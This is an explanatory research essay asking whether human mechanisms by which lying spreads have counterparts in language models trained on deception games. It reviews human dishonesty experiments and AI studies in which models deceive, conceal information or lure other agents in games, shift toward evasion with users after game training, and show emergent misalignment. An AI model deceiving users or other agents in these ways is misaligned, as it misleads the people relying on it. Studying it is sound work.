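# Which human mechanisms of deception spillover have counterparts in gradient-trained models

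## What deception spillover is and what a counterpart in a trained model would be

Deception spillover is a change in honesty in one setting that results from deceiving, or being trained to deceive, in another. Psychologists have studied whether people who lie repeatedly, or whose job or game permits lying, become less honest elsewhere. The same question now arises for language models because researchers train some of them on games that reward deceit. A model rewarded for lying to other players in a game might also lie more to its users.

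Werewolf is a typical game of this kind. A few players are secretly werewolves, the rest are villagers, and everyone debates and votes on whom to eliminate. The werewolves win by hiding who they are. Google DeepMind added the game to Game Arena, a public site where models compete, in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presented it as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that assistants need, and as a way to probe a model's capacity for deception without real-world stakes. Unlike training, a benchmark does not change the model. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, argue from shared methods and objectives that deceptive techniques built for games transfer directly to fraud and disinformation, but they do not measure how honest a game-trained model is elsewhere.

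### Deception, and what could spill over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is narrower because it requires making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, though she has tried to deceive John. Because people can also deceive with true statements or silence, the number of false statements can fall while deception stays the same or rises.

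The definition's reference to intention is hard to apply to a language model. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats intention as the central dispute and offers a functional definition based on outcomes instead. Outcomes alone are a weak criterion, as Shkolnikov (2026) shows in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with a program that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the program writes that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it writes that it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time the result reads like a cover-up, but the program produces the false report by chance, not because it misleads anyone.

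Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare a falsehood that benefits the speaker, such as a trader denying that they used the tip, with one that doesn't, such as a trader confessing to using it when they did not. If a model favours the falsehood only when it brings a benefit, the advantage of misleading is probably part of the cause. This suggests a usable standard for models that leaves conscious intent aside: a model deceives when it gives or withholds information in a way that tends to leave someone with a false belief, and that effect helps explain why it produced the output. Many experiments only count outputs that look deceptive, so their rates may include some outputs that were false by chance.

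Skill, willingness and form could each carry over from one setting to another, and they need separate measurements. Skill is how well a model can make someone believe something false. Willingness is how often it does so when it could be honest instead. A good poker player, for example, is skilled at deception but may still report expenses honestly. Form is the kind of deception the model uses: a flat falsehood, a misleading truth, an accusation or silence.

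Obeying an instruction to deceive is evidence of skill or compliance, but little evidence of willingness. The difference becomes visible when researchers remove the instruction. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived often when instructed to and much less when it had only an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed highly deceptive without being instructed to.

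Deception varies just as much in form. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) told one of four agents in a game which room would make its occupants lose points, without instructing it to deceive. All eight frontier models they tested hid this from the others at least some of the time. Claude Opus 5 lured other agents towards the bad room in 90% of its runs. Grok 4.6 withheld what it knew in 69% of its runs, by staying silent or going along with a plan that put someone in that room. A definition that required a false statement would miss much of Grok's deception.

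Training can change these quantities separately. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three hidden-role games, first by imitation of winning play and then with a reward for winning. They also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of assistant dialogues in which the model has a reason to hide bad news. During the reward stage, its win rate on the deceiving side rose from 52% to 74% against the opponent it trained with, but stayed at 37.5% against an opponent it had never met. In the assistant dialogues, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31%, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers showed no significant change, so the model replaced some falsehoods with evasion rather than becoming less honest overall. The experiment covers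 only one small model, and it cannot isolate the effect of practising deceit because the model also trained on the honest side of each game.

### Four mechanisms proposed for people

A habit is behaviour that repetition has strengthened and that continues in its usual context after the reward is gone. *Pro-environmental habits* gives the example of flossing, which starts as a deliberate choice and eventually follows toothbrushing automatically. A receptionist who has told callers for years that the manager is in a meeting might go on saying it after the manager has asked to take every call. Animal researchers test for this persistence by devaluing the outcome, for instance by poisoning the food that a lever delivers, and watching whether the animal still presses. The test is easy to get wrong in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation*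 that many apparent habits in earlier studies came from participants who still wanted the reward.

In emotional adaptation, a person's aversive response to their own dishonesty weakens with repetition. Someone who pads an expense claim by five pounds may feel guilty, feel less guilty the next month, and be padding claims by fifty by the end of the year. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot mentioned tax evasion, infidelity and doping as cases in which people recall small acts growing into larger ones, according to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, linked the escalation to a shrinking signal in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. The signature of emotional adaptation is lies that grow with repetition while the incentive to lie stays the same. Growth alone doesn't establish adaptation, because a person who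 is only learning what they can get away with would also tell bigger lies.

Self-image is a person's view of what kind of person they are, which their own conduct can confirm or change. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, proposed that it limits cheating, so that people cheat enough to profit but little enough to go on thinking of themselves as honest. For example, an office worker takes pens home but would never take their price from the petty cash. If he comes to think of himself as a bit of a crook, he loses a reason to be honest on his tax return and with his friends, as well as about stationery. The sign of this mechanism is therefore dishonesty that spreads to settings with little in common with the one where he practised it. The evidence for the theory is uneven. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists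 a failed attempt to reproduce the paper's finding about moral reminders.

Role framing presents deception as belonging to a part, a job or a game that permits it. An actor who speaks untrue lines on stage is not lying, because the actor does not mean the audience to believe them. In the game Werewolf, the werewolves do mean to fool the other players, but this is acceptable because everyone agreed to the rules. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a parenting example in which a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to be a good actor. If role framing is at work, the same deceptive acts should spill over less when the frame permits them, and the lying should stop when the game ends.

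### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve the model's score on the training material, then moves the weight in that direction.

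In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages, and is scored on how well it predicts what comes next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or a judge scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For instance, He and colleagues had the model play each starting position eight times and compared the results, then gave all of its turns in a game the same credit or blame. Such a reward doesn't refer to lying, and it reinforces lies only to the extent that they occur in games that end in a win.

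A persona is the character a language model models itself as when it writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by what persists across documents from one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona because their values stay the same. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge number of characters, since predicting a story or a forum thread requires modelling the people in it. They argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They are unsure how completely this explains a chatbot's behaviour.

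Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the standard case, a model fine-tuned on code with security holes expresses a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious character is more likely than a careful one to write such code unprompted, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice in general. They apply the same reasoning to honesty. If a developer wants a model to keep its operating instructions confidential, they predict that training it to feign ignorance of them would produce a persona more willing to lie, whereas training it to decline openly would not. This predicts spillover through something very like self-image, and it has not yet been tested.

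### What would count as a counterpart

A counterpart of a human mechanism is a process in a trained model that plays the same causal role and leads to the same testable predictions, even if it is implemented differently. A shared name or an apt metaphor is not enough. For example, psychologists and engineers both use the term "reinforcement", but that doesn't show that a model that was rewarded for lying has a habit of lying.

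The standard is harder to meet for some mechanisms than it looks. Lying that persists without reward is weak evidence in a model, because a finished model ordinarily receives no rewards and keeps behaving as training left it. A fairer version of the devaluation test would make lying a losing strategy, give the model evidence that it loses, and check whether the lies continue. For emotional adaptation, growing lies would not be enough evidence either, since reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent. The network would also need something inside it that restrains lying and that repetition weakens. A counterpart of self-image would be an internal representation of the model's own character that training alters and that carries the change into unrelated settings, so blocking the alteration should shrink the spillover. Role framing is the easiest to test, by keeping the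 deceptive training examples the same, changing only the text specifying whether deception is permitted, and comparing honesty afterwards.

None of this requires a view on whether models feel anything. The approach here resembles the treatment of belief in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), on which a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as having one predicts its behaviour. That paper also describes a difficulty that matters for games, which is that context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about goals, that a model doesn't adopt an objective as its own just because a prompt assigns it to a character. A model that lies when the prompt casts it as a werewolf has shown that it can play the role, but this doesn't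 establish that it has the werewolf's goals.

### Changes in the weights and changes in the conversation

A model's behaviour can change because its weights have changed or because the text in its context has. Training changes the weights, and those changes affect every later conversation until further training alters them. With the weights fixed, as Shkolnikov explains, the model's state depends only on the tokens it has processed so far, so nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless someone supplies the text again.

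Changes within a conversation can still be large. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated contest over resources announced their next moves, and 44% of the announcements were false even when the rules gave no permission to lie. Explicit permission raised the figure to 65%, and almost all of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed models through ten rounds of several games and found that some broke their commitments less often over time, some more often, and some at a steady rate. The earlier rounds are part of the text the model reads, and without them it would start a new conversation just as it started the first, so an increase over the rounds is different from emotional adaptation in a person, though it looks similar.

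Lying in a laboratory experiment leaves traces in a person's brain that remain afterward, whereas a model can tell many lies in one conversation and carry none of them into the next. Training is the closest thing a model has to practice that leaves a trace. To test for lasting spillover, researchers therefore have to question the trained model in a new conversation that doesn't mention the game, and compare its answers with those of the same model before the training.

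## Human experiments on practice, adaptation, self-image and role

The same before-and-after comparison would reveal lasting spillover in people, but very few human experiments measure honesty in a setting unrelated to the practice. Most track whether people lie more, or with less effort, as a single task goes on. They are therefore better evidence of how repetition affects lying than of whether lying spreads to other settings.

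### Practice and habit

Practice makes lying easier, at least while the practice lasts. Lying usually takes longer than telling the truth because the liar has to hold back the true answer, and psychologists measure the extra time with the Sheffield lie test. Participants answer yes-or-no questions about what they did that day, such as whether they drank water or greeted a police officer, and they lie or tell the truth depending on the colour of the answer labels. In *The ease of lying* (2011), Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues had one group lie on 25% of the trials, another on 50% and a third on 75%. Lying became easier for those who lied often and harder for those who mostly told the truth.

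This left open whether the change lasts, since the researchers measured it only while either lies or truths were more common. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) therefore added a phase of half lies and half truths before and after the training. Its 42 students answered two sets of questions. During training, one group always lied on the practised set and another group always told the truth on it. Everyone lied half the time on the comparison set throughout the experiment.

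On the comparison questions, the extra time the frequent liars needed to lie fell from 222 milliseconds before training to 53 during it, then rose to 180 afterwards. After training, the groups differed only on the practised questions, where lying took the frequent liars 24 milliseconds longer than telling the truth, compared with 131 for the group with balanced practice and 269 for the frequent truth-tellers. A student who had repeatedly denied drinking water could keep denying it with little effort, but was no quicker to lie about the police officer.

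The evidence for even the lasting part is weaker than those averages suggest. Each group had only 14 people, and the frequent liars already had the smallest delay on the practised questions before training. The change in response times from before to after training did not differ significantly between the groups, although the change in error rates did. The temporary part may have little to do with lying itself. Van Bockstaele and colleagues point out that people respond faster when they repeat a task than when they switch between tasks. A run of lies may make the next lie easier for the same reason that a run of additions makes the next addition easier.

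The main limitation of these experiments for studying spillover is that participants did not decide for themselves whether to lie. They followed a colour cue and gained nothing by lying. The results therefore concern skill at lying rather than willingness to lie.

To show a habit in the strict sense, people would have to choose to lie for a reward and then keep lying when the reward shrinks. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, tested something close to that. A seller privately drew a card, green for a good product or red for a bad one, then made a claim about the card and talked with a buyer, who had to guess its colour. With a high incentive, the seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing otherwise. With a low incentive, the seller earned €18 if the buyer guessed green and €12 otherwise. Some sellers started with the high incentive and switched to the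 low one halfway through, and others did the reverse.

Belot and van de Ven describe behaviour in the second half with an equation, which can be written as:

share lying = a + b × [(1 − λ) × h₂ + λ × h₁] + φ

Here a is the share of sellers who lie when the incentive is low, and b is how much a high incentive adds. The terms h₁ and h₂ equal 1 if the incentive was high in the first and second half, respectively, and 0 if it was low. The term φ is any general drift over time. The quantity of interest is λ, which is 0 if only the current incentive matters and 1 if only the past one does. If lying for a large reward creates a habit, λ is above 0, and sellers who used to have a high incentive should lie more than sellers who never had one.

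Neither experiment showed any sign that lying persisted after the incentive to lie fell. In the first, 138 students talked face to face. Sellers with a red card lied 87% of the time under the high incentive and 27% after it fell, while sellers who began with the low incentive had lied 48% of the time. Taken literally, those figures make λ negative, as if people were making up for their earlier lies. The second experiment, with 188 people using a chat window, included a group that kept the low incentive throughout, which helps to separate compensation from drift. That group also lied less over time. In the second half it lied 49% of the time, against 37% for sellers who had come down from the high incentive. That gap could easily be chance in a sample this small, so the compensation is uncertain.

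Lying could still gain the seller €6 after the incentive fell, so the conditions favoured continued lying. But the test was short. In the second experiment, each seller held a red card in only four of the eight rounds before the switch, and Belot and van de Ven accept that habits may need longer exposure. A receptionist who has put off callers for years has had far more practice than these sellers.

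Chowdhury, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Pre-planning and its effects on repeated dishonest behavior*, found carryover. They showed 194 students in South Korea a picture of one side of a coin and paid more for a report of heads, whatever the picture. In the first round, reporting heads earned 5,000 won (about $4.60) and reporting tails earned nothing. Some students saw heads and earned the money honestly, while the others saw tails and had to lie to get it. In the second round, everyone saw tails, and reporting heads earned only 1,000 won more than reporting tails. When the second round came as a surprise, 55% of the students who had seen tails in the first round lied in the second, compared with 30% of those who had seen heads. Of the 29 who lied for the larger sum, 27 lied again for the smaller one.

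The other half of the experiment makes it doubtful that the first lie led to the second. Chowdhury and colleagues told two further groups about both rounds in advance. In those groups, 53% and 54% lied in the second round, regardless of whether they had had a chance to lie in the first. The unusual figure is therefore the 30% among students who had earned money honestly and then met an unexpected temptation. An honest start may have made them more honest, rather than a dishonest start making the others less so. The second round also repeated the first with smaller stakes, so even a real carryover would show only that lying persisted within one task.

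### Emotional adaptation

The main evidence for emotional adaptation is an experiment by Garrett and colleagues that linked growing lies to a shrinking signal in the amygdala. Participants advised a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much money a glass jar of pennies held. They had a better picture of the jar than the partner did, and believed the partner didn't know how they were paid. In some blocks of 60 trials, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, while in others a high guess cost them money. The researchers also recorded each participant's advice on the same jars when accurate guesses earned both people the most. They compared this advice with the advice from the other blocks to estimate the size of each lie in pounds, without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess.

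Among the 55 participants, lies grew over a block when the participant stood to gain, but not when lying would cost them money. They overstated the jar's contents by about £7 on average when this cost their partner money, and by about £13 when both gained. Nobody told them whether a lie had worked, and the possible reward varied unpredictably from trial to trial, so they were probably not just learning how much they could get away with.

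A follow-up with 25 people compared lies that helped only the participant with lies that helped only the partner. The two kinds started at a similar size, but only the selfish ones grew. If repetition alone made lying routine, the generous lies should have grown too. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary in the same issue, describes the growth as small but gradual.

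Twenty-five of the 55 original participants did the task in a brain scanner. Their amygdala activity did not simply fall as time passed. What fell was the response to a lie of a given size, so that overstating a jar by £5 late in a block went with less activity than overstating it by £5 early on. Garrett and colleagues then connected this to behaviour from one trial to the next. If B is the brain signal and D is the size of the lie, the fall in the signal per pound of dishonesty between the previous trial and the current one is:

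Bₜ₋₁ / Dₜ₋₁ − Bₜ / Dₜ

They used this to predict how much the next lie would grow, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ, and found that a larger fall went with a larger increase. Both quantities include the size of the current lie, which could partly explain the link. However, the same calculation showed no significant link in the blocks where lying cost the participant money.

This is the only human result here that shows both parts of emotional adaptation, a weakening response and lies that grow as it weakens. It is less certain what the response consists of, because the amygdala is active in many emotional situations. A weaker signal therefore does not show which feeling has faded, or whether any has. Engelmann and Fehr say that the link to emotion needs firmer evidence, and suggest tracking participants' bodily arousal and asking how they judge their own conduct. They also suggest that people with a blunted amygdala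 response may form habits of dishonesty more easily, in which case habit and adaptation would be hard to tell apart.

A brain scan cannot show that the weaker response caused the larger lie. Garrett and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment that comes closer to showing a cause. Students who took a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and responded to it, were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo. Counting only the students who responded weakens the comparison, because they may have differed from the placebo group in other ways.

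Other experiments with repeated lying do not show the same growth. According to Belot and van de Ven, Abeler and colleagues reviewed 90 experiments in which people privately saw the result of something like a coin toss or a die roll and reported it for money. Participants who reported several times did not become clearly more or less truthful. The two findings may be compatible, because a lie about a jar of pennies can grow a pound at a time, while a lie about a coin toss is all or nothing. If escalation depends on small steps, it occurs only in certain tasks and is not a general effect of repeated lying.

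Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, studied the extreme of escalating dishonesty, where a person cheats at every opportunity. Participants judged which side of a box contained more dots in 100 trials. One side paid 5 cents and the other half a cent, regardless of which was correct. Among the trials where the correct answer paid less, participants who chose the better-paid answer in every one of the last tenth were counted as continuous cheaters. By this measure, 19 of 36 students became continuous cheaters in the first experiment and 15 of 78 in the second.

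The definition does not require the cheating to have increased. In the second experiment, the earliest unbroken run began on the first trial, so at least one person seems to have adopted a policy immediately rather than gradually. In the first experiment, students' average response time on trials where the better-paid answer was wrong fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds after their run began. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the students had stopped deliberating, but people get faster at almost any task with practice, and the comparison does not account for this.

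Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of data from the 25 people Garrett and colleagues had scanned is more informative, because it compares lying under different payoffs. By the end of the block in which lying helped the participant and hurt the partner, 52% were lying continuously. The figure was 72% when lying helped both and 8% when lying cost the participant money. The same people took part in every block, so continuous lying varied with the reward for it.

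The dots task included something close to a devaluation test. Before a final round, participants in the second experiment could choose to earn the same amount for either side, which removed any reason to cheat. Those who chose equal pay, including some who had been cheating continuously, stopped favouring the side that had paid more. A strong habit would have kept them pressing the old answer. But only five of the 15 continuous cheaters chose equal pay, and they answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 90% for the others who chose equal pay. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance or to the remnant of a habit.

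Reeck and Ariely reanalysed two older datasets in which cheating increased with repetition, but something else also changed in both. Sharma and colleagues had 89 people play four rounds of the dots task, each after a turn on a rigged slot machine. Continuous cheating rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth among those who lost money every time, and from 19% to 26% among those who always won. Most of the increase therefore came with mounting losses, which may have made people feel aggrieved.

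Welsh and colleagues gave some participants gradually increasing opportunities to cheat and gave others the opportunity abruptly, in the last five of 50 rounds. In the gradual group, 26% ended up as continuous cheaters, compared with 7% in the abrupt group. Participants' readiness to excuse cheating (for example, by agreeing that picking the wrong side is fine as long as one tried) partly explained the difference. This could reflect fading discomfort, but it could equally reflect people protecting their self-image.

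### Self-image

Most people who cheat in experiments cheat only a little. Engelmann and Fehr put the usual level at about 20% of the maximum, even when people are unlikely to be caught. Mazar and colleagues argue that self-image sets this limit. If so, making people think about their own standards should reduce cheating further, and their best-known experiment tested this with 229 participants.

Some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Some could tear out the worksheet and hand in only a score, so nobody could check it. Those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 solved grids when they could cheat, against 3.06 when they could not. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed only 2.77 when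 they could cheat, which suggested that the reminder had stopped cheating altogether.

A much larger replication did not find the effect. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined the results of 25 laboratories that repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, following a plan that the original authors had approved. In the main analysis, which covered the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than people who had listed books (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). In the original experiment, the Commandments group had claimed 1.45 fewer. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and the effect was no larger where participants were more religious.

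This counts more heavily against the moral reminder than against the theory behind it. In the replication, people who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, a difference that Verschuere and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. With so little cheating, a reminder had almost nothing to reduce. Medical Xpress (2018) reported both sides' explanations. The replication team suggested that the rewards and risks of cheating may have looked different to the original participants, who came from an elite university, but also that the original result may have been a chance finding. The original team pointed to the smaller groups in the testing rooms and to participants who now know more about research on dishonesty. Any of these explanations could be true, but later researchers still cannot rely on the effect.

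Even if the reminder effect were reliable, it would show only that thinking of oneself as honest restrains lying. For deception to spill over through self-image, lying would also have to change how people see themselves, and that change would have to weaken the restraint in other situations. Experiments on what people do after lying often find the reverse. Chowdhury and colleagues describe work by Gneezy, Imas and Madarász in which people who had deceived a partner were more likely to give to charity afterwards, as if to make up for it. People who knew they would later have a chance to donate also deceived more in the first place.

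Something similar may have happened in Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiment. Of the students who saw tails in the first round, 59% lied when they did not know what would follow, and 78% lied when they knew a second choice was coming. Among those who knew, 12 of 50 lied to get the large sum and then told the truth about the small one, compared with 2 of 49 among those who did not know. A person who balances lies against good deeds in this way becomes more honest after lying, so any spillover would be toward honesty.

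Reminding people of their own past lies also has mixed effects. In an online experiment with 892 people in its first wave and 368 in its second, researchers asked some participants to write about a time in the past year when they had been dishonest, then gave them a chance to cheat. Recalling dishonesty lowered cheating in a number puzzle that people did alone, but could raise dishonesty when the task was competitive. Perhaps people find it easier to excuse lying to a rival, which can feel like part of the contest, than reporting a false score in a solitary puzzle. The comparison group wrote nothing, so writing itself could have caused some of the effect.

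In their third experiment, Reeck and Ariely changed what people could see of their own behaviour. Half of the 79 participants in the dots task saw their total earnings after each answer, and the others saw how often they had chosen each side. The rate of continuous cheating was 45% in the first group and 10% in the second. The self-image theory would predict this difference, since a lopsided tally is hard to overlook. But the tally might also have made people feel that someone else was tracking their choices.

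That experiment also comes closest to measuring spread into another part of life. Reeck and Ariely asked participants how they would judge taking a ream of paper from work. The 22 continuous cheaters thought it as wrong as everyone else did, but expected to feel less ashamed if they did it. The question was hypothetical and came only after the task. Cheating may have reduced their shame, or people who feel little shame may be the ones who cheat.

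### Roles and permission to deceive

In the best-known experiment on a professional role, published in 2014, the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal had 128 employees of a large international bank toss a coin ten times in private and report the results for money. Half first answered questions about their work at the bank, and the rest answered questions about everyday life. Honest reports would average 50% winning tosses. The employees who had been asked about their work reported about 58%, and the others about 52%. Employees in other industries showed no such effect.

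Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo used the same method with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that thinking about work did not make the bankers significantly more dishonest. Many banks declined to take part, so those that agreed may have had unusually honest cultures. Or the first result may have been particular to one bank. Either way, the effect does not hold for bankers in general.

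If the original finding is right about that bank, it is evidence against spillover. Employees were more dishonest when they were thinking of themselves as bankers, while a comparison group with the same employer and culture reported almost honestly when thinking about other things. This suggests that dishonesty can stay within a role, although the experiment did not follow anyone from the office into the rest of their life. The experiment also differs from a game of Werewolf because no rule of banking permits an employee to misreport a coin toss.

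No published experiment appears to test directly whether playing poker, Mafia, Werewolf or another game of licensed deception makes people more or less honest afterwards. Belot and van de Ven asked participants how often they played bluffing games such as poker, but they collected the answers for another project and did not analyse them in this one. A correlation would not have shown that these games change honesty, since people who are comfortable with lying may be more drawn to them.

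The Sheffield lie test is the closest substitute. The experimenter instructed participants to lie, so they had full permission. They got better at the particular lies they practised, but the researchers did not test whether they were then less honest when they had a choice. No one compared instructed lies with the same lies told without permission either.

It would not be hard to test whether deceiving people in a game affects players' honesty afterward. Werewolf assigns roles at random, so the werewolves, who deceive, do not differ systematically at the start from the villagers, who try to catch them. The next day, researchers could have everyone roll a die in private and report the result for money, then compare the reports of former werewolves and former villagers. A third group playing a game without deception would show whether the villagers had changed too. Until someone runs this experiment,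 both the belief that lying stays within the game and the worry that it carries over into ordinary life rest on everyday experience.

### How far to trust these results

Research on dishonesty has also had serious problems. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign a statement of truthfulness at the beginning instead of the end. Various government agencies adopted the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five new experiments with 4,559 people and a close repetition of one of the original experiments with 1,235. The team, which included all five of the original authors, did not find the effect. The journal later retracted the 2012 paper because it contained fabricated data.

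The retraction matters here because much of the support for adaptation and self-image comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Mazar and Ariely also wrote the paper on self-image and cheating, and Ariely co-wrote both the brain-scanning study and the work on continuous cheating that reanalyses it. This overlap is not evidence that anything is wrong with the data in those studies, but confirmation by independent teams would be stronger evidence than another result from the same groups.

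Small samples are a more ordinary reason for caution. When an experiment has few participants, results vary widely by chance, and only an effect that happens to look large will reach statistical significance. Journals tend to publish significant results, so small published studies exaggerate effects on average. In the Ten Commandments experiment, for example, the original effect was about half a standard deviation, but the effect in the replication was close to zero. The evidence linking amygdala activity to the next lie comes from 25 people, and the evidence for a lasting effect of practice comes from groups of 14. Neither finding has been tested on a scale close to that of the 25-laboratory project.

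The effect of repetition most useful for comparison with language models is that practised lies become easier to tell. Two experiments found this improvement during practice, and because it is limited to the practised lies, it gives a clear prediction to test in models. Emotional adaptation is also a hypothesis worth testing, on the condition that the lies benefit the liar. The self-image theory leads to predictions about models too, but these need support from evidence on models because the human evidence that deception spreads is so weak. Role framing is intuitively plausible, but there is almost no direct data on it.

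The most consistent pattern in these experiments is that people lied when it paid and largely stopped when it did not. Belot and van de Ven's sellers adjusted within a few rounds, and the people in Garrett and colleagues' scanner adjusted from one block to the next. However, Belot and van de Ven note that Kajackaite and Gneezy found no strong effect of incentives when people were not lying to another player. The pattern is still a baseline for judging any claim of spillover, because a person who lies in a game that rewards lying and tells the truth afterwards may only be responding to the incentives in each situation.

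## What the training rules predict

The sellers in Belot and van de Ven's study mostly stopped lying once they no longer gained from it, but a language model trained to lie for a reward might keep lying after the reward is gone. For a model that makes only a single choice, the training rules are simple enough that we can work out their predictions by hand.

### Habit

Suppose a model faces the same question again and again, and either lies or tells the truth. Let p be the probability that it lies, and let z be the log-odds of lying, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 when lying and truth are equally likely, and they rise as lying becomes more likely. The standard rule in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, adjusts the weights after each answer:

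change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the answer)

The gradient is the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. The advantage is how far the answer's reward was above or below the average, so training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

Let a lie earn 1 and the truth earn 0. The average reward is then p, which gives a lie an advantage of 1 − p and the truth an advantage of −p. A small rise in z changes ln(p) by 1 − p times as much, and ln(1 − p) by −p times as much. Weighting each answer by how often it occurs gives the expected push on the log-odds:

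p × (1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−p) = p(1 − p)

The push is 0.25 when the model lies half the time and about 0.05 when it lies 95% of the time. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression, p(1 − p), for language models trained with a pass-or-fail reward. A common variant divides the advantage by the spread of the rewards, which changes the push to the square root of p(1 − p). The push then falls from 0.5 to 0.22 over the same range, so the slowdown is milder.

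If the truth now earns 1 as well, both answers have an advantage of 0 and training no longer changes p. In this simple case, a model that had reached a lie rate of 95% would keep lying at that rate however long training continued with these rewards, so lying would persist after it lost its advantage, as a habit does.

The resemblance is only partial, because repetition alone has no effect under the policy gradient. When rewards are equal, p is the same after a million lies as after one. The students in Van Bockstaele and colleagues' study got better at lying without being rewarded for it, which has no equivalent in the policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce examples, is closer to human practice. Each example of a lie raises the log-odds of lying by 1 − p, regardless of the reward the lie would have received.

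The same formula explains why well-established lying is hard to reverse. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 250 average updates to go from 5% lying to 50%, another 250 to reach 95%, and about 830 more to reach 99%. If the reward then switches to favour the truth, the return takes just as many updates. Sampling makes reversal even harder. With groups of eight attempts, like those He and colleagues used, a model that lies 95% of the time will produce eight lies in 66% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. At 99% lying, this happens in 92% of groups.

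In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that as one kind of outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. In their maze experiment, a small network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square that was much easier to reach. Within a few updates, it always retreated and never reached the goal. Similarly, a model that has settled on lying could keep lying even if honesty would bring more reward, because it almost never tries honesty.

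Language models rarely become certain of an exact wording, since the same lie can take many forms, but the gradient also vanishes when all the likely answers earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* and note that it can happen when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this weakness. At a lie rate of 95%, an honest example lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.95, 20 times the expected reduction from rewarding honesty.

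#### The devaluation test

Psychologists count a behavior as a habit only if it persists both after the reward stops and after its outcome is devalued. In the early animal experiment that *Investigating habits* describes, the researchers gave no reward during the final test. Otherwise, the animals could have learned during the test that pressing the lever now brought something unpleasant.

The two-choice model would pass this test automatically. It consists of a single number, z, and doesn't represent the outcome of a lie, so information about outcomes cannot affect it. But a large language model can represent what a game rewards and use that to choose its answer. The policy gradient strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded lie, which could be "lie in this situation" or "do what scores well here". Both earn the same reward in training, and they produce different answers only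 when the model has reason to think that lying no longer scores well.

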